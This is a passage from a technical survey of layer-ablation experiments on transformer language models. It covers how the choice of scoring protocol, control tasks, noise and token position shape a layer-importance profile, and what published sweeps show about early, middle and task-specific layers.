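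*Rethinking Layer Relevance* compares scores by using each to choose which layers to prune from Llama 3 8B, removing a quarter of the model separately for each of eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 70.0% for the intact model, 67.5% after pruning by accuracy, 57.4% after pruning by the divergence of the output, and 54.9% after pruning by perplexity. Accuracy had a built-in advantage, since it was also the final test. Which of the other two scores worked better depended on the benchmark: perplexity did much better on MMLU (59.0% against 35.1%), and divergence did better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions (72.1% against 62.1%). The experiment tests which layers are dispensable, so it doesn't show how often the scores peak at different layers.

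Some researchers measure the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving a layer instead of the change in output. They treat a layer as unimportant if it barely changes the vector's direction. This is much faster (about 9 minutes instead of 4.6 hours to prune a quarter of Llama 3 8B), but it can miss important layers because later layers can amplify a small change. In OLMo, layer 16 looks unimportant by this measure, but removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

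### Likelihood or generated text

Researchers can determine a model's answers on the same benchmark in more than one way. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of method changes the profile. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models on MMLU under three protocols. "Log-likelihood default" takes the answer option with the highest likelihood as the model's choice. "Log-likelihood continuation" uses the probability of the tokens that continue the prompt. Under "generation until", the model writes freely until it reaches a final answer.

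In both models, removing a layer did damage under the two likelihood protocols mainly when it was one of the earliest. Under generation, removing a middle or deep layer also lowered accuracy substantially. With the same questions and models, most layers past the first few would therefore seem dispensable for MMLU under likelihood but not under generation.

Song and colleagues then ran sweeps on other tasks. The drops below are the largest they report, as fractions of 1.

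| Task | Model | Protocol | Largest drop in accuracy | Where the damage was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 0.3 | early layers |
| MathQA (maths problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 0.06 | early layers, and less in the middle |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 0.8 | first few layers |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | likelihood | 0.6 | first two layers, and less at 8 and 10 |
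| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | Qwen3-8B | generation | over 0.5 | several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |
| GSM8K, with worked reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | generation | 0.6 or more | early and middle layers |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But nearly all their evidence for shallow knowledge comes from likelihood scoring, while their evidence for deep reasoning comes from generation. Their MMLU experiment shows that switching from likelihood scoring to generation can by itself move the damage to deeper layers. The location also varies somewhat within GSM8K. They describe Llama-3.1-8B as sensitive in its middle and deep layers when the prompt contains eight worked examples, but they place the sensitivity in the early and middle layers in the experiment in the last row of the table.

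The task probably matters too. Under likelihood scoring, ablating middle layers reduced MathQA performance slightly. When Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, MMLU accuracy held up at first but HellaSwag accuracy fell immediately, although both are multiple-choice tests.

Generated answers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under study. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and examined the text they generated. Without certain layers, Mistral put its code in malformed code blocks, which can stop the evaluation software from running it. Without layer 24, Mistral kept rambling after giving a valid answer. Its text became far more repetitive, but its task scores did not drop. They might have dropped if the scoring program had taken the last number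 in the text as the answer.

To separate arithmetic from writing, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 prompts such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:" and measured only the first answer token. In Llama, removing layers near the middle sharply reduced both the log-probability of the right digit and how often it ranked first. These were roughly the layers whose removal hurt GSM8K. Errors can't accumulate over a single token, so this result partly addresses the earlier concern about long solutions. An experimenter who finds a peak on generated text can check it with little compute by running a one-token version of the task.

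Output length also complicates the measurement, because a summary that stops early will usually share fewer words with a reference summary even if every sentence in it is good. *DepthKV* (2026), which studies pruning layer by layer in models that summarise long texts, finds that pruning certain layers makes the summaries shorter, and that the shortening correlates strongly with a loss in ROUGE-1, a measure of this word overlap. *DepthKV* interprets these as layers that sustain informative content. They may be, but the shorter length could also explain the lower scores.

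### Subtracting a control profile

Early layers that every task needs can dominate a raw profile, and Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL for this reason. Instead of excluding layers by hand, an experimenter can run the same sweep on a control task and subtract its profile:

$$S_l = D_l(T) - D_l(C).$$

The control should match the task in length, format and vocabulary, and differ only in the ability it requires. For "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", a reasonable control is "What is the last number in (7 + 5) - 6?", which uses almost the same tokens and also has a one-digit answer.

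Here is an invented example for a model with eight layers.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task KL | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Control KL | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task values add up to 8.0, of which layer 0 accounts for half and layer 3 for only 22.5%. The differences between task and control add up to 1.8, and layer 3 accounts for 1.5 of that, or 83%. The peak moves from layer 0 to layer 3 because ablating layer 0 does nearly as much damage to the control as to the task.

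If the control task also requires the ability under study, subtracting its damage removes the hub along with everything else. If the intact model is much more confident on one task than on the other, the same damage may produce KL divergences on different scales. One check is to compute the ratio of task damage to control damage as well as the difference. In the example, the ratio is 1.03 at layer 0 and 6 at layer 3, so both methods agree. Ratios become unreliable where the control damage is close to zero.

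The size of the disturbance can also affect the result. Noël compared rarely active directions found by a trained method with similar ones from a random control. The trained directions had 0.68 times the effect of the control directions by raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect when each divergence was divided by the size of the change to the residual stream. In a layer sweep, a layer may write longer vectors on the task prompts than on the control prompts, so those lengths are worth measuring.

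### The effective number of layers

It is useful to have one number for how concentrated a profile is. Let $p_l$ be layer $l$'s share of the total damage, so that the shares add up to 1. The effective number of layers is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_l p_l^2}.$$

If ablating any one of $k$ layers does the same damage and ablating any other layer does none, each of the $k$ shares is $1/k$, their squares add up to $1/k$, and $N_{\text{eff}} = k$. In the invented example, the squared shares of the raw profile add up to 0.314, which gives 3.2 effective layers. After subtraction they add up to 0.704, which gives 1.4. A perfectly flat profile would give 8.

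The shares are proportions of the summed single-layer effects, which need not equal the damage from removing all the layers together. $N_{\text{eff}}$ also does not depend on where the layers are. Two equally important layers give $N_{\text{eff}} = 2$ whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the model, so finding a band still requires looking at the curve.

Subtraction can produce negative differences, which mean that removing the layer harmed the control more than the task. Shares then stop making sense as proportions. If the difference at layer 6 were −0.2 instead of 0, the total would fall to 1.6 and layer 3 would appear to have 94% of the damage, although nothing about layer 3 had changed. The simplest solution is to plot the negative values as they are, and set them to zero only when computing shares:

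$$p_l = \frac{\max(S_l, 0)}{\sum_k \max(S_k, 0)}.$$

Setting negative values to zero introduces a bias. If the task and control profiles are identical and the eight differences are independent, normally distributed noise, about half of the differences will be negative and become zero, and the average effective number will be about 2.9 instead of 8. Noise therefore looks like a moderately concentrated profile. A low effective number is only meaningful if the total difference is clearly greater than zero. A large negative difference suggests that the control doesn't match or that there are too few prompts.

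### Error bars and near-flat profiles

The usual way to estimate the noise is the bootstrap, which resamples the prompts. Each resample consists of $N$ prompts drawn at random with replacement from the original $N$. The whole profile, including the subtraction and the effective number, is recomputed on each resample. After about a thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the values at each layer give an error bar. All the layers should use the same resamples, because a difficult prompt tends to raise the score of many layers at once. If each task prompt has its own control prompt, the pair should stay together.

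Error bars matter particularly where two large numbers nearly cancel. At layer 0 in the example, if 4.0 and 3.9 had independent errors of 5%, their difference of 0.1 would have an error of about 0.28. If the true difference were 0.4, layer 3 would still be the peak, but its share would be 71% instead of 83%, and the effective number would be 1.8 instead of 1.4.

In a near-flat profile, noise determines which layer has the highest estimate. Suppose that ablating any one of 32 layers causes a true damage of 0.30, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 0.34 on average, and with new prompts each layer has only a 1 in 32 chance of being highest again. The bootstrap does not fully reveal this problem because it resamples the prompts that happened to favour the top layer, so that layer will rank highest in far more than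 1 in 32 resamples. A better test is to choose the top layer on half the prompts and measure its lead on the other half. If the lead disappears, the profile has no established peak.

A fixed threshold has a similar weakness. Zhang and Nanda count an attention head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. On the invented raw profile, layer 0 would pass this threshold at 2.3 standard deviations, while layer 3 would fail at 0.6. After subtraction, layer 3 is at 2.5. The standard deviation here measures the spread between layers, not the measurement error. If 32 layers differ only by noise, there is still a roughly three in four chance that at least one passes the threshold in either direction.

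Using more text can overturn a result as well as shrink the error bars. Noël reports that several explanations that were statistically significant on 96 text sequences, and held up across subsets of them, failed on 384. Repeating a sweep on new prompts is therefore safer than relying on the bootstrap alone.

### Which token to measure

Noël's main finding is that the score also depends on the token position where one ablates and measures. His experiments concern sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large dictionary. To test a latent, researchers usually subtract it from the residual stream at the token where it is most active and record the resulting KL divergence in the next-token prediction. But that token can differ from one autoencoder to another, so two autoencoders may be tested at different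 places in the text.

To isolate the effect, Noël trained six autoencoders for each of two small Gemma models, using the same initial weights so that their latents would correspond. Any two autoencoders had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents in one model and 11.3% in the other. Apparent differences between autoencoders on particular latents made up 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in the scores when each autoencoder used its own tokens, but only 0.0% and 2.4% when they used shared tokens. Another rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% instead of 2.4% in the second model, so the choice of rule accounts for some of the improvement there. In an earlier analysis that also used each autoencoder's own tokens, differences between positions for the same latent made up 67.4% of the variance, much more than differences between latents.

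Noël also measured how much of an effect remained three tokens after the ablated one. The values below are for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and give the divergence at that later token as a fraction of the divergence at the ablated token.

| Layer | 5 | 12 | 19 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect remaining three tokens later | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.078 | 0.021 |

The effect on later tokens shrinks as the ablation moves deeper, by a factor of 18 from layer 5 to layer 24. The obvious explanation is that a change can reach later tokens only through attention in the remaining layers, and only one layer remains after layer 24. Noël treats the mechanism as unsettled because his predictions about the rate of decline failed, and only the order of the four values matched what he expected.

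Whole layers are much larger than single latents, and the ratios may differ for them. But the bias seems likely to run in the same direction in a sweep that ablates at some tokens and scores later ones, as Csordás and colleagues do. If layers 5 and 24 had equal effects at the ablated token and the ratios above applied, layer 5 would look 18 times as important three tokens later. A sweep that ablates every position avoids this problem, because the layer is also missing at the token being scored. It still averages over positions, though, and a few unusual ones can dominate the average. Noël recommends leaving out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text.

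## What sweeps show in standard transformers

Sweeps of ordinary transformers on general text mostly give similar profiles. Skipping the first layer, and in some models the second, ruins the output. Skipping any single layer in the middle does little damage, and the damage rises again at the last layer or two. There are also peaks in damage for particular tasks, but seeing them usually requires scoring one task on its own.

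### A spike, a tolerant middle and a late rise

In work that began in 2024, Lad and colleagues studied this pattern in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran their main sweeps on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They skipped each layer in turn and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer $l+1$ ran before layer $l$.

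The swap tests how much neighbouring layers depend on each other. Let $u_l(x)$ be what layer $l$ adds to the residual stream when it receives $x$. After two layers, the intact model has

$$x + u_l(x) + u_{l+1}\big(x + u_l(x)\big),$$

and the swapped model has

$$x + u_{l+1}(x) + u_l\big(x + u_{l+1}(x)\big).$$

If neither update depends much on the other, the two sums are almost equal and the swap does little harm. Skipping layer $l$ removes a whole term from the sum. In the middle of the models, swapping did less damage than skipping. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations there could run in either order, though they say this needs further experiments.

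Under these interventions, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. That range almost certainly excludes the first layer, because skipping or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. With the first layer skipped or swapped, the model spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Accuracy on three benchmarks showed the same pattern.

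Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, found a similar tolerance in LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers and an intact perplexity of 5.47. Of the 31 layers they could test, they could remove 21 one at a time with perplexity rising by less than 0.5. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, a rise of 0.5 here means a loss increase of $\ln(5.97/5.47) \approx 0.087$ per token. Layer 12 was the cheapest, at 0.22 in perplexity or 0.039 in loss. Layers 0 and 1 were catastrophic. (The 21 layers are not dispensable together: the best set of eight layers that Basu and colleagues found raised perplexity to 11.61.)

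They also tried to predict the damage without a full sweep. They added a small error to the embeddings and tracked the relative error, which is the error's squared size divided by the squared length of the residual stream. For each layer, $\rho$ is the relative error after the layer divided by the relative error before it, so a layer with $\rho = 1$ leaves the relative error unchanged. In LLaMA-2-7B, layer 12 had the $\rho$ closest to 1, at 1.043, and layer 0 had 9.41. Across all the layers, though, the rank correlation between the damage and the distance of $\rho$ from 1 was only 0.46. In Mistral-7B it was 0.12, indistinguishable from zero. The layers that can be removed with the least damage are also in different places in the two models. The layers this measure picks in LLaMA-2-7B, all of which can be removed with little damage, are scattered from 7 to 14, while Mistral's most removable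 layers are 23 to 27.

A sweep can show a sharp peak at one middle layer for a single task even when removing any one middle layer barely changes the loss on general text, because that loss is averaged over tokens that mostly don't involve the task. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a certain layer, and skipping that layer divides the probability of the right token there by 20. The loss on that token rises by $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, but the average loss rises by only 0.03, which is less than the smallest increase from removing any single layer of LLaMA-2-7B.

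### Four proposed stages

To explain the outline, Lad and colleagues propose that a transformer works in four stages. They support each stage with measurements other than ablation.

In the first stage, *detokenization*, early layers combine the pieces of words and names. A tokenizer may split "refurbishments" into several tokens, none of which means much alone. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found a head in layer 2 whose attention changes when the last four tokens of a sequence form a single word. The word's last token then attends most strongly to its first, which does not happen in sequences without such a word.

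In the next stage, *feature engineering*, the layers build up information about meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. In the middle layers, the logit lens still gives a very spread-out distribution over next tokens, so the model has the information but has not yet turned it into a prediction.

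The third stage, *prediction ensembling*, starts around the midpoint. The logit-lens distribution begins to approach the model's final output distribution, and the layers contain more and more "prediction neurons", MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the probability of particular tokens. Their density peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. To test whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on them to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. If many neurons contribute to the same prediction, removing one layer's contribution should have little effect.

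In the last stage, *residual sharpening*, "suppression neurons" that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons. The norm of the MLP outputs also grows. When Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers from the second half of a model twice, the output distribution became more concentrated than in the intact model.

The four stages fit the profile well because the sensitive layers at each end would do work that no other layer does, while the middle layers would make many overlapping contributions. But the sweep alone separates only the ends from the middle, and the boundaries between the stages come from the other measurements. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. All four stages serve every kind of text, so none of them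 is a processing hub for one task.

### Why the first layers are so sensitive

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. It converts each token's vector into the form the later layers use. They describe it as depending only on the current token, which can't be strictly true of a layer with attention. Skipping this layer leaves the token's identity in the residual stream, but in a form that later layers never received in training. Much of the damage may therefore come from this unfamiliar input (spoofing) rather than from lost information (deletion).

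Vector lengths support this account. Basu and colleagues found that the residual stream vector in GPT-2 small becomes about 11 times longer in layer 0. Layer 1's normal input therefore consists almost entirely of what layer 0 added, with only a small part coming from the original embedding.

Basu and colleagues also compressed parts of GPT-2 small one at a time. Aggressively compressing only the first matrix in layer 0's MLP raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000. Compressing any one whole layer from 6 to 10 left perplexity between 26 and 29. They warn that their crude pruning inflates these numbers. With a pruning method that takes activations into account, the gap between the most and least sensitive components within a layer shrinks from about 600-fold to between 3-fold and 7-fold. The size of a spike therefore depends heavily on the method used to damage the layer.

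Their explanation for the spike can't hold in general. They suggest that errors introduced inside layer 0 are harmful because they escape the layer's damping, which in GPT-2 small cuts the relative error from the embeddings to about a quarter. But in LLaMA-2-7B, layer 0 multiplies the relative error by 9.41, and removing the layer is still catastrophic.

Another cause is the massive activations that early layers write into the residual stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge in a single layer and then keep a stable direction that constrains attention in later layers. The models use them to create attention sinks, a few tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of the text's content.

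A head needs such a token because its attention weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations in the layers after those activations first appear. The heads then copy nearly the same values from those tokens at every position, which acts as a constant added to the attention output.

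*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces part of the mechanism to normalisation. Suppose a residual stream vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000 and the others are about 1 in size. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000^2 + 4095}{4096}} \approx 15.7.$$

If we ignore the learned factors, RMSNorm changes the large entry to 64 and shrinks all the others to about 0.06, whereas they would stay near 1 in an ordinary token without the large entry. The next sublayer therefore reads almost the same vector whatever information the small entries hold, and a head can learn to use a token with that vector as a safe place for unused attention.

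In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied appear after layer 1, one of the two catastrophic layers in the sweep by Basu and colleagues. This suggests but doesn't prove that the spike at layer 1 comes largely from losing these constant activations. Skipping layer 1 and writing the activations back by hand would test this. If most of the damage disappeared, the layer's processing of the text would account for only the rest.

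Individual weights may also matter. Nepal and colleagues link the sensitivity of the earliest layers to work by Yu and colleagues on "super weights", a very small set of parameters that a model needs to write fluently. Nepal and colleagues also removed the sublayers separately. Removing the MLP from layer 1 of Qwen or layer 2 of Llama caused complete failure, while removing the attention heads did less damage.

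Almost any text requires all of these early functions, so an early spike has very high concentration and very low specificity. A spelling task, for example, could be an exception, but the experimenter would have to show that the early layers matter more for spelling than for other tasks on the same words.

### Cornerstone layers and Shapley values

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with Shapley values, which also take account of what happens when several components are missing. In game theory, these values divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $n$ attention and MLP sublayers, and $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when only the sublayers in the set $S$ are active. The Shapley value of sublayer $i$ is

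$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the sublayers. The bracket is the accuracy gained by adding $i$ to the sublayers in $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum equal to the average gain over every order in which one could add the sublayers one by one.

An invented model has three sublayers, A, B and C. Without A, it scores 25%, which is chance level. With A alone it scores 45%, and with A and at least one of B and C it scores 75%. The three sublayers can be ordered in six ways.

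| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Removing one sublayer at a time would give a drop of 50 points for A and 0 for B and C, because B and C can replace each other. The Shapley values give A 40 points of credit and B and C 5 each, which adds up to the full 50 points above guessing.

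An exact calculation is impossible for a real model. Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, and so $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, possible sets. Zhang and colleagues removed at most four sublayers at once, and only neighbouring ones, which takes 248 runs by their formula. They argue that removing more would reduce the model to guessing anyway, and that distant sublayers interact less than close ones. They expect the shortcut to overestimate the values but preserve their order, and they acknowledge that it may introduce bias. Because so few sublayers are missing at a time, their estimates can't differ much from those of an ordinary ablation of single sublayers, and the method would miss a backup at the other end of the model.

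They therefore also ran the ordinary ablation. The "cornerstone" sublayers are the three with the highest Shapley values in each model. The accuracy drops are averages over the six tasks and the sublayers in each group. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, replaces each MLP with eight alternatives and uses only some of them for each token.

| Model | Shapley share of the top three | Drop without one cornerstone sublayer | Drop without one other sublayer |
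|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

If the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B were equally important, any three would account for 4.7% of the total importance, so a 29.1% share for three sublayers is clearly concentrated. The cornerstone sublayers are near the start of all three models. In Llama 3 70B, they are the attention and MLP of layer 0 and the MLP of layer 3. Mixtral still scored better than guessing on five of the six tasks with a cornerstone sublayer removed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using only some experts for each token helps Mixtral avoid relying too much on any single mixture-of-experts layer.

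The cornerstone layers matter on all six tasks, so they fail the specificity test. The tasks also all have short, fixed answers, and Song and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods suggests that such tasks may miss damage from ablating middle layers that would show up in longer generated answers.

### Layers that matter for mathematics

The maths layers found by Nepal and colleagues are the best published example here of a task-specific peak. The drops of 60 to 80% at layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B and at layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are far larger than sampling noise. The smaller of the two maths benchmarks has 500 problems, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

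Nepal and colleagues tested whether post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from general text, changes which layers matter. For each model, they compared the base version with one trained to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers mattered in nearly all of them. They conclude that the structure forms during pre-training. The result is useful for applying a base model's ablation results to models trained from it. It is weaker as evidence of stability, because the versions share most of what they learned in pre-training and are not independent replications.

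Ablating attention and the MLP separately narrows the location further. At layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 in Llama, both contributed to the damage. At layer 18 in Llama, removing attention had little effect, while removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer.

The example answers in the paper suggest that the removed layers matter for arithmetic rather than for mathematical reasoning as a whole. One problem asks how many hours a person needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the right division, but gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also set up the right steps, but gave 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. One answer per model is weak evidence, but it agrees with the single-token arithmetic test by Shrestha and colleagues, in which removing layers near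 the middle of Llama made the right digit less likely.

The comparison with TriviaQA supports specificity, but it is not quite fair. A trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, even if an ablated model rambled, whereas a maths answer needed the right final number. However, the base and reinforcement-trained Llama models were prompted to think step by step on both kinds of question, which may have made their trivia and maths answers more similar in length than Qwen's.

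To explain why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues measured how each layer regroups the tokens. They sorted the token vectors after layer 0 into clusters, did the same after every later layer, and compared the two groupings with normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, D) = \frac{I(C, D)}{\big(H(C) + H(D)\big)/2}.$$

$I(C,D)$ is the information that grouping $C$ gives about grouping $D$, and $H$ is the entropy of a grouping. The value is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. It fell sharply on a prompt with 14 maths problems and their solutions, between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. It barely changed on a prompt with 20 trivia questions.

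The falls coincide with the maths layers, and Nepal and colleagues conjecture that these layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, to one another. They rightly call the analysis exploratory. It uses one prompt per task, and they note that the trivia prompt has less varied tokens, which alone might keep its groupings stable.

### Abstract reasoning in the middle layers

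Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place a broader ability, abstract reasoning, in the middle layers. They mainly study Qwen3-8B and compare it with four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

They began with attention heads. On ten grade-school maths problems, they recorded the length of each head's output at every generated token. They then estimated two quantities for each pair of heads. The first is how much information is available only from the two heads together and remains so at the next token, which indicates that the heads combine information. The second is how much information both heads carry individually and keep, which indicates that they preserve it. Heads with a high combining score were most common in the middle layers.

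The next experiment tested whether those layers represent abstract rules. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words but follow the same pattern, ABBA. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a probe to identify the pattern from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on sequences with a different vocabulary. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where a second probe became worse at identifying the visible token. This is good evidence that middle layers write information about the pattern, but a probe can't show that the model's output depends on it.

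For that, they skipped each layer $s$ and measured the change in the update of a later layer $l$:

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \tilde u_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert},$$

where $\tilde u_l$ is what layer $l$ adds when layer $s$ is missing. A value of 1 means that the change is as large as the normal update. The largest disturbances tended to come from middle layers. This also held when they skipped a layer only while the model read the prompt, so what it writes there continues to influence the generated answer. In a more direct test, they subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input of one later layer and recomputed only that layer, with similar results.

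Unlike an ordinary ablation profile, these measurements are of the disturbance inside the model, not at the output. In the sweeps by Lad and colleagues, skipping the first layer does the most damage, whereas here the outer layers disturb later updates less than the middle ones do. A large $D$ is therefore not a reliable sign of a large loss in performance, and it may partly reflect the length of the vector that a layer writes.

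Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on grade-school maths changed as they cumulatively removed attention heads from all but the first and last layers. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads that combine information, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they started with the heads that preserve information. The comparison with random removal shows that the number of missing heads alone doesn't explain the fastest drop. But they did not run the same comparison on a task without reasoning, so the combining heads might be equally important for ordinary text.

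The middle region is too broad to be a very concentrated processing hub, and its specificity is untested. Its position and extent also vary between models. It starts early in Qwen3-4B, spreads over more layers in Qwen3-14B, alternates with preserving layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and is diffuse in Gemma. Llama's maths layers, 15 and 18 of 32, are in the middle of the model, but Qwen-2.5-7B's peak, at layer 23 of 28, is much closer to the output.

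## How the peak moves with depth and model size

Nepal and colleagues found the maths layers at relative depths of 0.48 and 0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B but at 0.85 in Qwen-2.5-7B, although the two models are similar in size. It would be useful to predict where a peak found in one model will appear in another, especially if the other model is much larger and a full sweep takes a lot of compute.

A peak might have the same layer index, the same relative depth or the same height in two different models. We can infer little about the other two from evidence that one of them matches.

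### Index, relative depth and height

Suppose a peak is at relative depth 0.35 in both a 32-layer model and an 80-layer model. With layers numbered from 0, the peak is at layer 11 in the smaller model ($0.35 \times 31 \approx 10.9$) and layer 28 in the larger one ($0.35 \times 79 \approx 27.7$). An experimenter who expected the layer number to stay the same would look at layer 11 of the larger model, which is at relative depth 0.14, and miss the peak by 17 layers.

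A given range of relative depths contains fewer layers in a shallow model than in a deep one, so placing the peak within that range is a stricter claim about the shallow model. For example, the range from 0.6 to 0.7 contains two layers of a 28-layer model (17 and 18) and eight layers of an 80-layer model (48 to 55).

It is hard to tell whether a peak keeps its layer index or its relative depth by comparing models with similar numbers of layers. A peak at layer 9 of a 28-layer model has a relative depth of 0.33. In a 32-layer model, it would be at layer 9 if it kept its index and at layer 10 if it kept its relative depth. Few published peaks are precise enough to tell these apart.

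Relative depth also poorly describes where the two ends of a profile fall. The early spike from skipping the first layer is at layer 0 in models of any depth, and the late rise stays in the last layer or two. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found a matching pattern in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers rotated the residual stream by similarly large angles across models, while the middle layers rotated it less in deeper models. Only peaks between the two ends are good candidates for a rule based on relative depth.

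### Skipping layers in shallow and deep models

The best evidence from skipping layers locates a boundary in the profile rather than a peak. Using ten grade-school maths problems, Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer at every token position up to a randomly chosen one and measured the effect on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected later tokens much more than skipping one in the second half, which had hardly any effect except at a few layers near the top. They found the same in the 8B and 405B versions. The 8B, 70B and 405B models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the boundary stays near the middle, at about layers 16, 40 and 63 respectively, rather than at a fixed layer index.

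The boundary appears only when one measures the effect on later tokens. For the token currently being predicted, the second half of the 70B model was about as important as the first. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens reuse.

Part of the decline would follow relative depth in any transformer, because the share of layers left to carry a change to later tokens falls steadily. But this would produce a gradual slope, whereas Csordás and colleagues found a fairly abrupt change. Other measurements, which don't involve later tokens at all, change at about the same place. One is the length of a layer's update relative to the stream it reads,

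$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert x_l \rVert},$$

which drops sharply around the middle of the 70B model. The direction of the updates changes there too. Through much of the first half, they tend to point against the existing stream and so erase part of it. After the middle, they tend to point along it. The logit lens also starts to approach the model's final prediction at this point.

The Qwen 3 models show the decline less clearly. The 8B and 14B versions resemble Llama, but the 32B version behaves differently. Its early layers each seem to add information without building on what the others computed at earlier tokens. The model starts to combine information across tokens only at about layer 40 of 64, a relative depth of 0.63, and a single layer seems to gather features from many of the layers before it. A larger model can therefore use its layers differently from smaller models in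 the same family, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would have missed this.

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models directly, without ablating anything. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the large model's residual stream at layer $l$ from the small model's stream at layer $m$, and computed the relative error

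$$\frac{\lVert x^{14B}_l - f_{lm}(x^{1.5B}_m) \rVert}{\lVert x^{14B}_l \rVert}.$$

Csordás and colleagues found that layers at equal relative depth matched best between a 28-layer model and a 48-layer one, and they describe the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one. This is the pattern expected if the large model does the same computation in smaller steps, in which case layer 14 of the small model would best match a layer around 24 in the large one. If the large model instead repeated the small model's computation in its first 28 layers and then did something new in the other 20, the best match would be layer 14.

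This is useful evidence about the order in which information appears in the residual stream, but it doesn't locate a peak in damage, because two streams can match well at layers whose removal would do no harm. The experiment also covers just one pair of models from one family, because training all the maps took 80 days of GPU time.

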